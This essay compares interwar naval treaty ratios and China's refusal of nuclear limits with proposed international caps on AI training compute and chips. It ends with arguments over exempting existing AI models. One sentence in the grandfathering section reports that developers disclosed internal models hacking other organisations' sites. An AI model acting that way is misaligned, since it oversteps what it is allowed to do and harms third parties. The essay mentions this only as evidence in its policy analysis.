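The Japanese delegates accepted that some countries were more vulnerable than others and offered "a small quantitative adjustment" to allow for this. But they did not explain how a country could be allowed more than the common limit without turning the limit back into a ratio. The plan also raised the problem of who counted as a country. John Dulanty, the Irish Free State's delegate, took no position on the merits but pointed out that if every power could build to the limit, his government would have the same theoretical right. Britain's opponents could worry about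 how many such rights the British Commonwealth would hold. New Zealand, which relied on the British fleet, opposed the plan because it would have cut that fleet sharply.

Davis's main reply was that equal navies do not produce equal security, which he defined as each country's superiority in its own waters. That superiority depends on ships, but also on distance, coastlines, fortifications, air and land forces, and how many distant possessions a navy must protect. A country "endowed by nature with a superior power of defense" would, with an equal fleet, have far more than it needed to defend itself. Japan kept its ships close to home, while the United States had two oceans to cover and Britain had interests all over the world.

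The Japanese navy's estimate that 70 per cent was enough supports him. If the estimate was right, a fleet equal to America's would have been over 40 per cent larger than Japan needed to defend itself against the United States. Japan could answer that it might have to fight Britain and the United States together. The Washington battleship ceilings allowed those two 1,050,000 tons to Japan's 315,000, and even a common limit would leave Japan outnumbered two to one. But to send its whole fleet to the Pacific, Britain would have had to leave Europe unguarded, which no British government was likely to do in 1936.

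Davis's claim that the Washington Conference had established equal security was weaker. Hughes had refused to discuss strategy in 1921, but Davis now defended the same ratio with a long list of strategic needs, most of them American or British. The 60 per cent figure may have been about right strategically, particularly once Article XIX had stopped new American bases near Japan. If so, that was partly luck, because the negotiators had calculated it on a different basis.

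He also argued that parity was a ratio too, 1:1, so Japan was only replacing one ratio with another. This is true but does not answer the complaint about rank, since 1:1 is the only ratio that puts nobody second. Instead of parity, the United States offered to reduce all fleets proportionally, which would have kept Japan at 60 per cent.

In November 1934 the British had tried to deal with status separately, by suggesting that Japan's equality of national status be recognised while each navy declared a building programme that would leave the fleets near their existing proportions. If Japan had objected only to its lower rank, the offer would have met much of its objection and required little sacrifice from anyone. Japan insisted on an actual common limit, which suggests that by 1934 its navy wanted the ships, or at least the freedom to build them.

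### The ratio or expansion in China

Japan's resentment of the ratio and its expansion in China are competing explanations for the end of the treaties. The resentment came first. The navy had objected to 60 per cent since 1921, and the crisis over the London treaty came more than a year before the Japanese army seized Manchuria in September 1931. The London treaty also discredited the politicians and admirals who had signed it, which helped their opponents take control of naval policy.

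The ratio explains the timing less well. Japan had lived with it for twelve years and had renewed it in 1930 on better terms than in 1922. Japan then conquered Manchuria and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations, which had condemned the conquest. A government that meant to go further in China had to consider whether the United States would interfere, so a fleet that could keep the Americans out of the western Pacific became much more valuable. Events in China also changed American policy and made a compromise harder for Washington. Davis said that the United States would not reduce its relative security "bearing in mind the situation in the Far East".

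Hall (1982), a history of naval limitation between 1927 and 1936, focuses mainly on rivalry between Britain and the United States and treats Japan and Germany as later threats. This is a useful corrective, because the treaties had nearly failed before Japan turned against them. *PEACE AND DISARMAMENT*, a comparative history, looks instead at the politicians, diplomats and departments inside each country. In Japan, these groups still disagreed in the last week. The Ashburton Guardian's *JAPAN REMAINING* (1936) relayed a report in the *Asahi* newspaper that the Foreign Office wanted to keep persuading the other delegations and to win over world opinion, while naval spokesmen demanded an early break.

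The evidence fits the view that the ratio helped the navy's hard-liners win the argument in Tokyo, and that expansion in China determined what they did with their victory. In the autumn of 1934 the naval staff was already asking for designs for what became the *Yamato* class, battleships of more than 60,000 tons. The Washington Treaty limited a battleship to 35,000 tons, and no likely ratio would have allowed ships that large.

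The United States might have settled the quarrel by conceding 70 per cent in 1921, while the moderates were still in charge in Japan. It would have given up little, and Kato would have had an easier time at home. But Japan received almost exactly 70 per cent overall in the 1930 treaty, and the quarrel got worse. By 1934 even the offer of formal equality could not have settled it.

American and British leaders were not very alarmed when Japan left. They thought they could win any building race that followed, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the *Washington Post* saw "no cause for excitement". They were right that the United States could outbuild Japan, but Kato's successors no longer thought this was reason enough for Japan to stay.

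### Germany's equality of rights

Germany started behind because it had lost the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and its navy to six old battleships and some smaller vessels, and prohibited tanks, submarines and military aircraft. The victors had written into the treaty that these limits would make possible a general limitation of armaments. When the World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, Germany could therefore argue that the other powers had promised to limit their own arms. It demanded "equality of rights", meaning that the others should either accept limits like Germany's or leave Germany free to build up its forces.

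France had an objection much like the one Davis made to Japan. Germany had about 65 million people to France's 40 million, and more heavy industry. If the two armies were equal, Germany would be stronger in any long war because it could expand its army faster. France wanted security guarantees before giving up its lead, while Germany wanted equality before discussing them.

German delegates stayed away from the conference that autumn until Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted, on 11 December 1932, that Germany should have equality of rights "in a system which would provide security for all nations". Each side could emphasise the part that mattered more to it, equality or security. Adolf Hitler became chancellor seven weeks later.

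In October 1933 the Western powers supported a plan in which Germany would accept supervision at once, but the heavily armed countries would start scrapping weapons only after about four years. Hitler cited the delay as his reason for leaving both the conference and the League. Germany was already rearming in secret, so he might well have rejected a better plan. But he could present his departure as a protest against second-class treatment, and many people outside Germany thought the grievance was genuine. Earlier German governments had demanded equal treatment for years, and the other powers conceded it in principle only when those governments were close to losing power.

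In June 1935, Hitler accepted a ratio in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, which allowed Germany 35 per cent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. Germany could have 45 per cent in submarines and could claim the right to equality. The two governments described the 35 to 100 ratio as permanent.

A country accepts a ratio more easily when it raises the country's existing limit and the country has no immediate hope of exceeding the new one. This helps explain why Germany welcomed 35 per cent when Japan could not tolerate 60. The new ceiling replaced the naval limits of Versailles and was so far above Germany's existing fleet that German shipyards would need years to reach it. It also undid part of the ranking imposed after the war. Under the Washington battleship ceilings, 35 per cent of Britain's 525,000 tons is 183,750, slightly more than the 175,000 allowed to France.

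Britain expected Germany to build a navy with or without an agreement. If that forecast was right, 35 per cent was a real limit. The agreement also gave Britain's legal approval to ships that the Treaty of Versailles had prohibited, and Britain did not consult France. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, less than four years after it was signed, so Germany's acceptance of a lower rank proves only that it suited him for a time.

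### China stays outside

China's position differs from Japan's. China argues that it has so few nuclear weapons that nobody should limit them yet, and it does not demand the same number as the United States and Russia.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, compared with 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia (quoted in Vesti.az, *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении*, 2026). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the Chinese total at about 600 in July, with more in production. China's arsenal is growing quickly from this low base. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and that the U.S. Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Reaching 1,000 by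 then would mean adding about 95 a year, twice the average since 2019.

China set out its terms most fully in a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). It said that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" and should continue to make drastic, verifiable and legally binding reductions. It also said that all the nuclear powers should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe", but did not say how many warheads the United States and Russia could have under those conditions.

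New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to respect its main limits for another year, but President Donald Trump declined and sought talks that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The day before the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that arms control was impossible without China, because of its "vast and rapidly growing" stockpile (Kimball, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, 2026).

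Ambassador Shen Jian promptly replied that China would not take part "at this stage" because its forces were "not on the same scale", as Fortune (2026) reported. He regretted the end of New START and urged Washington to accept Putin's offer. In October the Foreign Ministry again called the American demand unfair and unreasonable. At the United Nations that week, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, called for drastic cuts by "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal" (Xinhua, *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field*, 2026). He evidently meant the United States, though SIPRI counts Russia's arsenal as the largest.

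On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump told Fox News that the Chinese were willing to stop building if he would cut 2,000 American weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published statement left out the usual demand that the others make deep cuts before China will negotiate. Trump's account is second-hand, and an omission is weak evidence of a new policy, but if both are meaningful, China has begun to state its terms for limiting its arsenal.

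The Arms Control Association argues in *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) that Beijing uses the formula about special responsibility to avoid serious talks. This seems right. The United States and Russia have already scrapped most of the warheads they had in the 1980s, and China still did not consider conditions ripe for talks. A country exempted because its arsenal is small also has an interest in leaving "small" undefined while that arsenal grows. But China's argument is more than an excuse, since a state with an eighth of its rival's warheads has good reason to be wary of a freeze.

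### Three arsenals under the usual rules

The table applies the rules to SIPRI's totals, which include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| Rule | American ceiling | Russian ceiling | Chinese ceiling | What would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 | China stops building |
| 50 per cent cut by each | 2,521 | 2,710 | 310 | China scraps half of a much smaller force |
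| Equal ceilings at the American level | 5,042 | 5,042 | 5,042 | Russia scraps 378, China may build 4,422 |
| Equal ceilings at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | The United States scraps 4,042 and Russia 4,420, China may build 380 |
| Equal ceilings at the Chinese level | 620 | 620 | 620 | The United States scraps 4,422 and Russia 4,800 |

A freeze would hold China at 12 per cent of the American total, a far lower share than the one Japan rejected. It would also leave China with about 380 fewer warheads than forecast for 2030, but would not block anything the United States and Russia are known to be planning. Equal ceilings at the American level would let China multiply its arsenal by eight, while ceilings at the Chinese level would require the United States and Russia to scrap nearly nine-tenths of their warheads before China gave up any.

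Counting only weapons ready for use brings the figures closer together but does not remove the problem. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. If China accepted the same ceiling, and all 620 of its warheads counted toward it, China could still add 930. At the pace implied by the American forecast, it would not reach the limit until the mid-2030s. An American administration could announce that it had finally brought China into a treaty, but the treaty would permit a Chinese force two and a half times as large as today's.

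Three-way limits also raise a problem that the two-sided talks of the Cold War did not. If the United States, Russia and China each have a ceiling of 1,550 warheads, Russia and China together have 3,100. American planners who expect to face both will say that equality leaves them outnumbered, much as Japan could say in 1936. Whether this matters depends on what the warheads are for, since a country that only needs to retaliate against cities does not need to match two rivals at once. Trump told Fox that "you only need about ten", and then that cutting deeply was "a hard thing to do".

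China's standard for a sufficient force offers some hope, because it does not depend on matching anyone. Hui Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, argues that Beijing is not rushing to reach parity. Chinese leaders built their force of the 1980s to strike back at Soviet cities, and stopped building once they thought it could. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main adversary, and worried that American missiles could destroy most of their small force on the ground and missile defences could stop the rest. In Zhang's account, they want enough warheads that some would get through both.

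Many people in Washington read the same buildup as a bid for parity, or as preparation for coercing China's neighbours or fighting a limited nuclear war. Zhang's history is persuasive about what started the buildup but less reassuring about where it will end. A total of 1,000 warheads would still be well below New START's limit of 1,550, but the white paper's phrase, "the minimum level required for national security", sets no numerical limit. The Chinese government can raise that level whenever it judges that American defences have improved, and no other government can check the calculation.

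### Proposals for including China

In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, proposed that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France start by freezing the size of their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers. They would also promise not to add warheads to their existing missiles and bombers. Meanwhile, the United States and Russia would return to sustained talks on a replacement for New START.

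China would gain the promise about warheads. The United States and Russia have warheads in storage that they could put on existing missiles, and no treaty now stops them. China has fewer in reserve and would have to build more. But the freeze would still restrict China most, because it is expanding fastest, and Beijing would want to know how long the freeze would last. If the American-Russian talks failed, a freeze that China had accepted as temporary would become a lasting inferior position. To set the baseline, the parties would also have to decide whether filling an empty silo counts as growth, because China has built some 320 new missile silos since 2020.

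The bargain Trump described would deal with part of this by making the leader give something up first, or at least at the same time. If the United States scrapped 2,000 warheads and China stopped at 620, the American lead would fall from about eight to one to about five to one. China would accept a frozen asymmetry, though one much smaller than today's. The effect on China would depend largely on which American warheads were scrapped. Scrapping 2,000 from the retired and reserve stocks would hardly change the forces facing China, and the United States cannot cut 2,000 from its deployed force if that force is anywhere near the old limit of 1,550.

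Zhang's analysis suggests that limits on missile defence could also be part of a trade, as they were in 1972. In its white paper, China criticises at length the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and Golden Dome, the missile defence system that Trump is building. If Beijing judges how many warheads are enough by how many would get through, a limit on interceptors might lower the number it wants. But Trump would have to restrain one of his favourite programmes, and the United States would have to accept a limit on defences that it also wants against Russia and North Korea.

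Beijing prefers a rule that doesn't depend on counting weapons. Since 1994 it has asked the other four powers for a treaty in which each promises not to use nuclear weapons first. The treaty would treat all five equally regardless of the size of their arsenals, which would solve the problem of rank. But it would do little about the buildup, since nobody could verify the promise and China could keep it while adding warheads. The United States also relies on the possibility of first use to protect its allies.

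The United States and Russia could instead limit themselves and leave China out until it passes an agreed number of warheads. The London treaty of 1930 had a similar clause. France and Italy had not accepted its main limits, so Britain, the United States and Japan could exceed theirs if a country outside those limits built new warships that threatened them. A clause like this might let Washington and Moscow return to 1,550 deployed warheads now, with a right to reconsider if China reached, say, 1,000. China would not have to sign anything, but it would know that reaching 1,000 might lead the other two to reconsider their limit. It might also treat the figure as permission to build almost that many.

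## What a limit on AI training would freeze and what it would equalise

AI developers also start from unequal positions. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a page from a research group that tracks the industry, puts the United States and China far ahead of every other country, and within them a few companies train the largest models. Most proposed treaties would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count these in FLOP (floating-point operations) and write the totals as powers of ten, so a limit of 10^25 is ten times as high as one of 10^24. More compute has generally produced more capable models. Developers can estimate how much compute a model will need before training begins, but nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do.

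A cap on the compute used to train a single model sets the same ceiling for every developer's next model. It resembles the Washington Treaty's limit of 35,000 tons on a single battleship more than its limit of 525,000 tons on a fleet. It does not restrict how many models a developer trains, how many chips it owns or what its researchers know, and it usually does not apply to existing models. A developer that leads in any of these areas therefore still leads when the cap takes effect.

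### What the 2025 draft bans and what it exempts

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at everything until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body.

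The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to open its code and data to the technical body and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 covers further training of existing models, which developers routinely do to improve a model's skills. The draft puts all training of a model that predates the agreement in this category.

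By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24. Their owners could go on using them.

| | What the owner keeps | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models | The right to run them, whatever their size | Further training runs above 10^23 FLOP |
| New models | Runs up to 10^24 FLOP, with approval from 10^22 | The right to match an existing model above 10^24 |
| Chips | Ownership, and use for permitted work | The right to keep large clusters unmonitored |
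| Chip factories | Production under monitoring | Freedom to expand, if the council caps output |
| Know-how | What researchers already know, and work on specific applications | Research that makes general models more capable or cheaper to train |

The draft therefore lets companies keep existing models but not train new ones at the same scale. A company with a model trained using 10^26 FLOP may run it indefinitely but may not train a replacement with even a fiftieth of that compute. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, where training could exceed 10^24 FLOP.

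Scher and colleagues exempt existing models partly because developers have published many of them for anyone to download, and no government can recall the copies. These include DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. A country that had never trained a large model could download either one and have a model trained with more compute than the limit allows. The exemption most benefits companies whose best models used more compute than these and are private.

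The draft cites the Washington Treaty and START as precedents for a limit below current practice. Those treaties made the parties scrap ships and missiles, but the draft does not require anyone to delete a model. It is closer to the ten-year break in battleship building that Hughes proposed, without the scrapping that went with it.

Article IV makes no exception for a training run already under way. Hughes gave the United States credit for half-built battleships, but a developer halfway through a run of 10^26 FLOP would apparently have to stop. It could keep the unfinished model and add at most 10^23 FLOP in a further run. The limit applies to each run, so inspectors would have to prevent a developer from training the same model in several successive runs.

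These rules give developers a reason to finish large models before the agreement takes effect, just as it mattered to Japan whether the *Mutsu* had entered service in time. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued through two years of negotiation, the largest exempt model would have used about 25 times as much training compute as the largest model at the start.

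### One developer past the line and one short of it

Suppose developer A has a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and developer B has one trained with 10^23, so A is ahead by a factor of 1,000. Under the draft, each may train new models with up to 10^24 FLOP.

B can use this allowance to train a model with ten times the computation of its present one. The same allowance is much less useful to A, because a new model at the limit would have a hundredth of the computation of A's present model. Further training of existing models also favours B, since an additional 10^23 FLOP doubles the computation in B's model and adds 0.1 per cent to A's.

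Once B has built to the limit, A's lead falls from a thousandfold to a hundredfold, and it cannot shrink further under a fixed cap on computation. The draft therefore freezes A's position but leaves B some room to grow. A strict freeze would have been worse for B, holding it at 10^23. But B needs permission to use that room, and either the American or the Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve its run. A sister draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues for a halt, has the same thresholds but treats 30 days of silence from the international authority as approval, unless the authority extends the period.

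Under a cap on training, A also keeps the chips it no longer needs for giant training runs and can use them to run its existing model. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A company that stops training could therefore run many more copies. Some models also give better answers when they spend longer on a problem, which takes more chips per question, so A could use its spare chips for that too.

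Ownership of AI chips is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. They rent much of it to others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was then using 10 to 15 per cent of the world total. The 2025 draft would put monitors in these companies' data centres but would not redistribute the chips.

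### Thresholds below and above the largest runs

Other proposals set the limit at different levels. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, four of which give a figure. In July 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Proposal | Ban above | Ban compared with Grok 4 | Monitoring or licensing from |
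|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 500 times lower | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 50 times lower | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | Twice as high | 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Twice as high | 10^25 |

The limits of 10^24 and 10^25 are far below the frontier. They would halt the leaders at once and leave them with existing models that nobody could lawfully match by computation alone. A limit of 10^27 would let a developer whose largest run is the size of Grok 4 double its computation and let everyone else catch up, which invites the criticism that Vladivostok received. Licensing from 10^25 would still give governments a say over the largest runs, so this headroom would be conditional.

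A fixed limit can change from one type of ceiling to the other while governments are still discussing it, and the higher limit may already have done so. Fivefold annual growth doubles the size of the largest training run about every five months. If that trend has continued since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, developers would have passed 10^27 around the end of that year and reached roughly 5 × 10^27 by December 2026. This is an extrapolation, and the leading companies publish little about their training runs. But if it is roughly right, a limit that its proponents set above existing models in 2025 would now halt the leaders and exempt the models they had built in the meantime.

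The height of the cap also determines how much a lead in chips matters for training. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The H100 is an Nvidia chip and the usual unit for comparing AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Horinger at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1.2 million H100s.

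If each site ran at half its peak speed on a single model, Colossus 2 would reach 10^27 FLOP in about three weeks and Horinger in nine and a half months. To reach 10^24, Colossus 2 would need half an hour and Horinger seven hours. Under the low cap, the American site's advantage in chips makes almost no difference to the largest model it can train. Under the high cap, both sites have the same legal limit, but Colossus 2 could train more than a dozen models at that limit in the time Horinger takes to train one.

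### Limits on computing capacity

If a treaty limited the chips themselves, the choice between a freeze, a ratio and an equal ceiling would matter in much the same way as it did for battleships. Existing chips would count towards the limit, so a party above it would have to switch some off.

Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list limit processing speed, in operations per second. Miotti and colleagues prohibit more than 10^19 and Aguirre more than 10^20, equivalent to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. If the higher limit applied to a whole data centre, Horinger, the Chinese site, could add roughly 20,000 H100s, while Colossus 2 would be at more than ten times the limit. Under the lower limit, Horinger would have to shrink by seven-eighths and Colossus 2 by about 99 per cent. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100s in early 2028, so even the higher limit would soon restrain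 it. Either country could also build more data centres, unless the treaty limited its total.

An equal limit on national totals would be much harder on one country than the other. If the United States has ten times China's capacity, a ceiling at China's level would require the United States to give up nine-tenths of its chips, while a ceiling at the American level would let China increase its stock tenfold.

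Scher and colleagues mostly avoid choosing between a freeze and equal ceilings by limiting what people do with chips rather than how many each country has. But their draft lets the council cap the world's annual chip production at enough to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. They do not specify how to divide the output. If each country could only replace what it had, the cap would freeze national shares, and the United States and China would have to argue over the baseline before either could accept the cap.

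The draft treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. The technical body would approve chip sales between members by default, but each sale of manufacturing equipment would need the council's agreement. A country without advanced factories could therefore buy chips more easily than it could start making them, and the United States or China could block its purchase of the equipment.

### A 10 to 1 ratio without a treaty

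The most explicit ratio proposed for AI comes from an American congressman and would not need China's consent. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, on 25 August to ask for export rules that would keep China's total AI computing capacity at or below 10 per cent of America's (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The total would include chips China made as well as those it bought.

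AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) describes a mechanism under which American companies could sell only chips slightly better than the best that China could produce in quantity. Intelligence agencies would assess Chinese production every year. Sales would stop when the American lead fell below 10 to 1 and could resume when it rose above that.

Moolenaar's rule limits China to a fixed share of the American total but doesn't limit the United States. At Washington in 1922 Japan accepted 60 per cent of a fixed American ceiling, so it knew how large the American battle fleet could get. Under Moolenaar's rule, China's allowance would rise as the United States built more, but so would the absolute gap between them. If the American total went from 100 units to 200, China's limit would go from 10 to 20 and the gap from 90 to 180. This fits Moolenaar's stated aim of an "ever-widening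 gap" if he meant the difference and not the ratio.

Whether the rule would allow any sales today depends on whose estimate the government uses. The table sets American capacity at 100, so China's limit is 10.

| Estimate | Chinese capacity | What the rule would do |
|---|---|---|
| MUFG, from world shares | 20 | Stop sales, with China at twice its limit |
| AI Frontiers, smallest likely lead | 11 | Stop sales |
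| AI Frontiers, largest likely lead | 8 | Allow China to add about 2 |
| King, chips that China owns | Under 5 | Allow China to at least double its stock |

The first row comes from MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary that puts the US share of the world's computing capacity at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. In April 2026, AI Frontiers put the US lead between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. A month later, King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projected that China would own less than 5 per cent as much capacity as the United States that year, a US lead of more than 20 to 1.

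Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Chinese companies can rent American chips over the internet, and King calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 per cent to what China has. That would raise the last figure in the table from about 5 to 8. Moolenaar's total covers only chips made in China or sold there, although he wanted separate restrictions on renting. Production estimates also vary widely. For 2025, the Commerce Department expected Huawei to make up to 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000. A yearly assessment based on the wrong figure could wrongly allow or block a year of orders, and the chips would remain in use long after anyone corrected the mistake.

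Refusing to sell American chips to China could not keep the country below 10 per cent if its own factories alone took it past that level. That seems a long way off. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, as Huawei does, and gets nearly three times as much computing capacity from each unit of it. Together, these give Nvidia a lead in output of about 200 to 1. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 to 1, but Nvidia's advantage per unit grows to 9 to 1, so its overall lead would still be about 100 to 1.

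This suggests that American export decisions will affect the national ratio more than Chinese factories will in the next few years. It is not a forecast of that ratio, because China has other chipmakers and the United States has other suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly argues that three million H200s, an advanced Nvidia chip, in 2026 would give China more computing capacity than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

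The Trump administration chose a looser ratio in its January 2026 rule, which lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do. According to AI Frontiers, this could mean as many as two million chips. Sales on that scale could nearly triple the 1.12 million AI chips that an earlier count, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, attributed to China. Moolenaar's rule limits a country's whole stock, while the administration's limits one year's sales of one product. Selling China one chip for every two sold at home steadily reduces an existing lead of about 10 to 1.

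### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

A fixed legal limit on training computation would permit better models over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A common estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, though Barnett reports estimates from 3 to as high as 60. At a factor of three, a run of 10^24 FLOP a year from now would match one of 3 × 10^24 today, and a run of the same size in two years would match one of 9 × 10^24.

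In the example of the two developers, this helps B. A trained its old model with 100 times as much computation as B could lawfully use for one model. If efficiency triples every year, B could match that model in a little over four years without exceeding the cap. If efficiency instead rises 60-fold every year, B would need about 13 months. A's old model also benefits from better methods of further training, but only within the limit of 10^23.

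This assumes that B learns the new methods. A can train new models under the cap too, and it may have more researchers and better unpublished techniques. If A kept its discoveries secret, its new models would outperform B's trained with the same computation, and A's lead would then come from know-how instead of size. The draft would make this secrecy harder by requiring developers to show inspectors the code for any run above 10^22 and to use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

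A shortage of chips would not stop B from making its own discoveries. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute the original experiments required for 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations would have been possible with only eight H100s. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was worth around two years of ordinary progress, yet the experiments that introduced it took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250 of the level at which monitoring would begin under the 2025 draft.

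Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and the unpublished work of companies such as OpenAI and Google, so innovation took more computing power than they show. The published experiments are also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so caps may slow future discoveries more than they would have slowed past ones. But researchers short of chips would also learn to use them more efficiently. Barnett's finding weakens the case for using a 10 to 1 lead to hold China back, since Chinese developers probably have enough hardware to keep improving their methods.

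A treaty could offset this progress by lowering the limit. If efficiency triples each year, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 operations to about 3 × 10^23 after one year and 10^23 after two to keep the permitted capability constant. In a little over four years it would reach 10^22, the level at which monitoring now begins. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, can perform that many operations in about a week. The treaty would then have to cover much smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Under the draft, the technical body's director could lower the limit for 30 days in an emergency, but either the United States or China could veto an extension.

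Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research. They propose this for safety, but the more successful the ban, the longer it would also preserve A's lead. Without new methods, B could build up to the cap and then make little further progress towards A's old model.

The old models may weaken such a ban. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI was not obviously capable enough to contribute much to creating superintelligence. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading companies, so the right to keep running these models had become more valuable. If a model can find better training methods by itself, restricting human researchers accomplishes much less. Barnett argues that governments would then have to monitor how people use such models as well as how they train them. Such monitoring would take away part of what the 2025 draft lets the leaders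 keep.

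## Fairness to late entrants in AI agreements

When a limit on AI training exempts existing models, their owners keep models that nobody else may lawfully build. Lawyers call this grandfathering, a term they also use for rules that hand out future rights in proportion to past use. Philosophers have debated it mainly over greenhouse gas emissions, because climate agreements have often let the heaviest polluters go on emitting more than others, but much of that debate also applies to AI.

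### The case for exempting existing models

A defender of the exemption can argue that an agreement needs the consent of those with the most to lose, that the leading companies broke no law by training their models and invested expecting to use them, and that people understand a model that has been in use for a year better than one nobody has trained yet. If these premises are right, a treaty should stop new training above the limit and leave existing models alone.

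The premise about consent is plausible, since the United States could refuse to sign a treaty that made its companies delete their best models, but it is a point about bargaining power. Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, accepts that a country may be right to take the only climate deal on offer, but says this doesn't make the terms legitimate, just as paying protection money doesn't justify extortion. The premise also helps anyone else who can wreck the agreement, including China, and does little for a country that cannot.

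The premise about lawful investment goes back at least to the seventeenth century, when John Locke argued that people could acquire unowned land by working it, provided they left enough and as good for others and wasted nothing. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, extends the idea to shared resources. He imagines a lake where people gradually add boats until it becomes crowded. The authorities then license the existing boats and issue no new licences, so a newcomer has to buy one from an owner. Bovens sees little wrong with this, and thinks countries that began using the atmosphere when there was plenty of room have a similar, though weaker, claim.

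On his account, the claim covers only what people did before their use became harmful, whether or not they knew about the harm. In the case of AI, if a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is too dangerous to build, its owner has no good claim to it. If it is safe, the defender has to explain why a newcomer may not build one too. The defender needs the third premise to argue that only the old model has a record.

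That answer is reasonable for models that millions of people have used, but much weaker for models that companies keep to themselves. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. The premise also supports exempting a well-tested model regardless of who runs it, rather than giving its developer an exclusive right.

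An exemption can also keep old technology in use for too long. The American Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict standards for new industrial plants and largely spared existing ones. Some plants that seemed close to retirement in 1970 were still running 45 years later. Their owners could do routine maintenance without meeting the new standards, but not modifications that increased emissions, so they had an incentive to describe modifications as maintenance. AI companies would have a similar incentive to stretch the definition of permitted retraining for an exempt model. They might also keep running the model after learning to build a safer one of the same size, because the treaty would prohibit the replacement.

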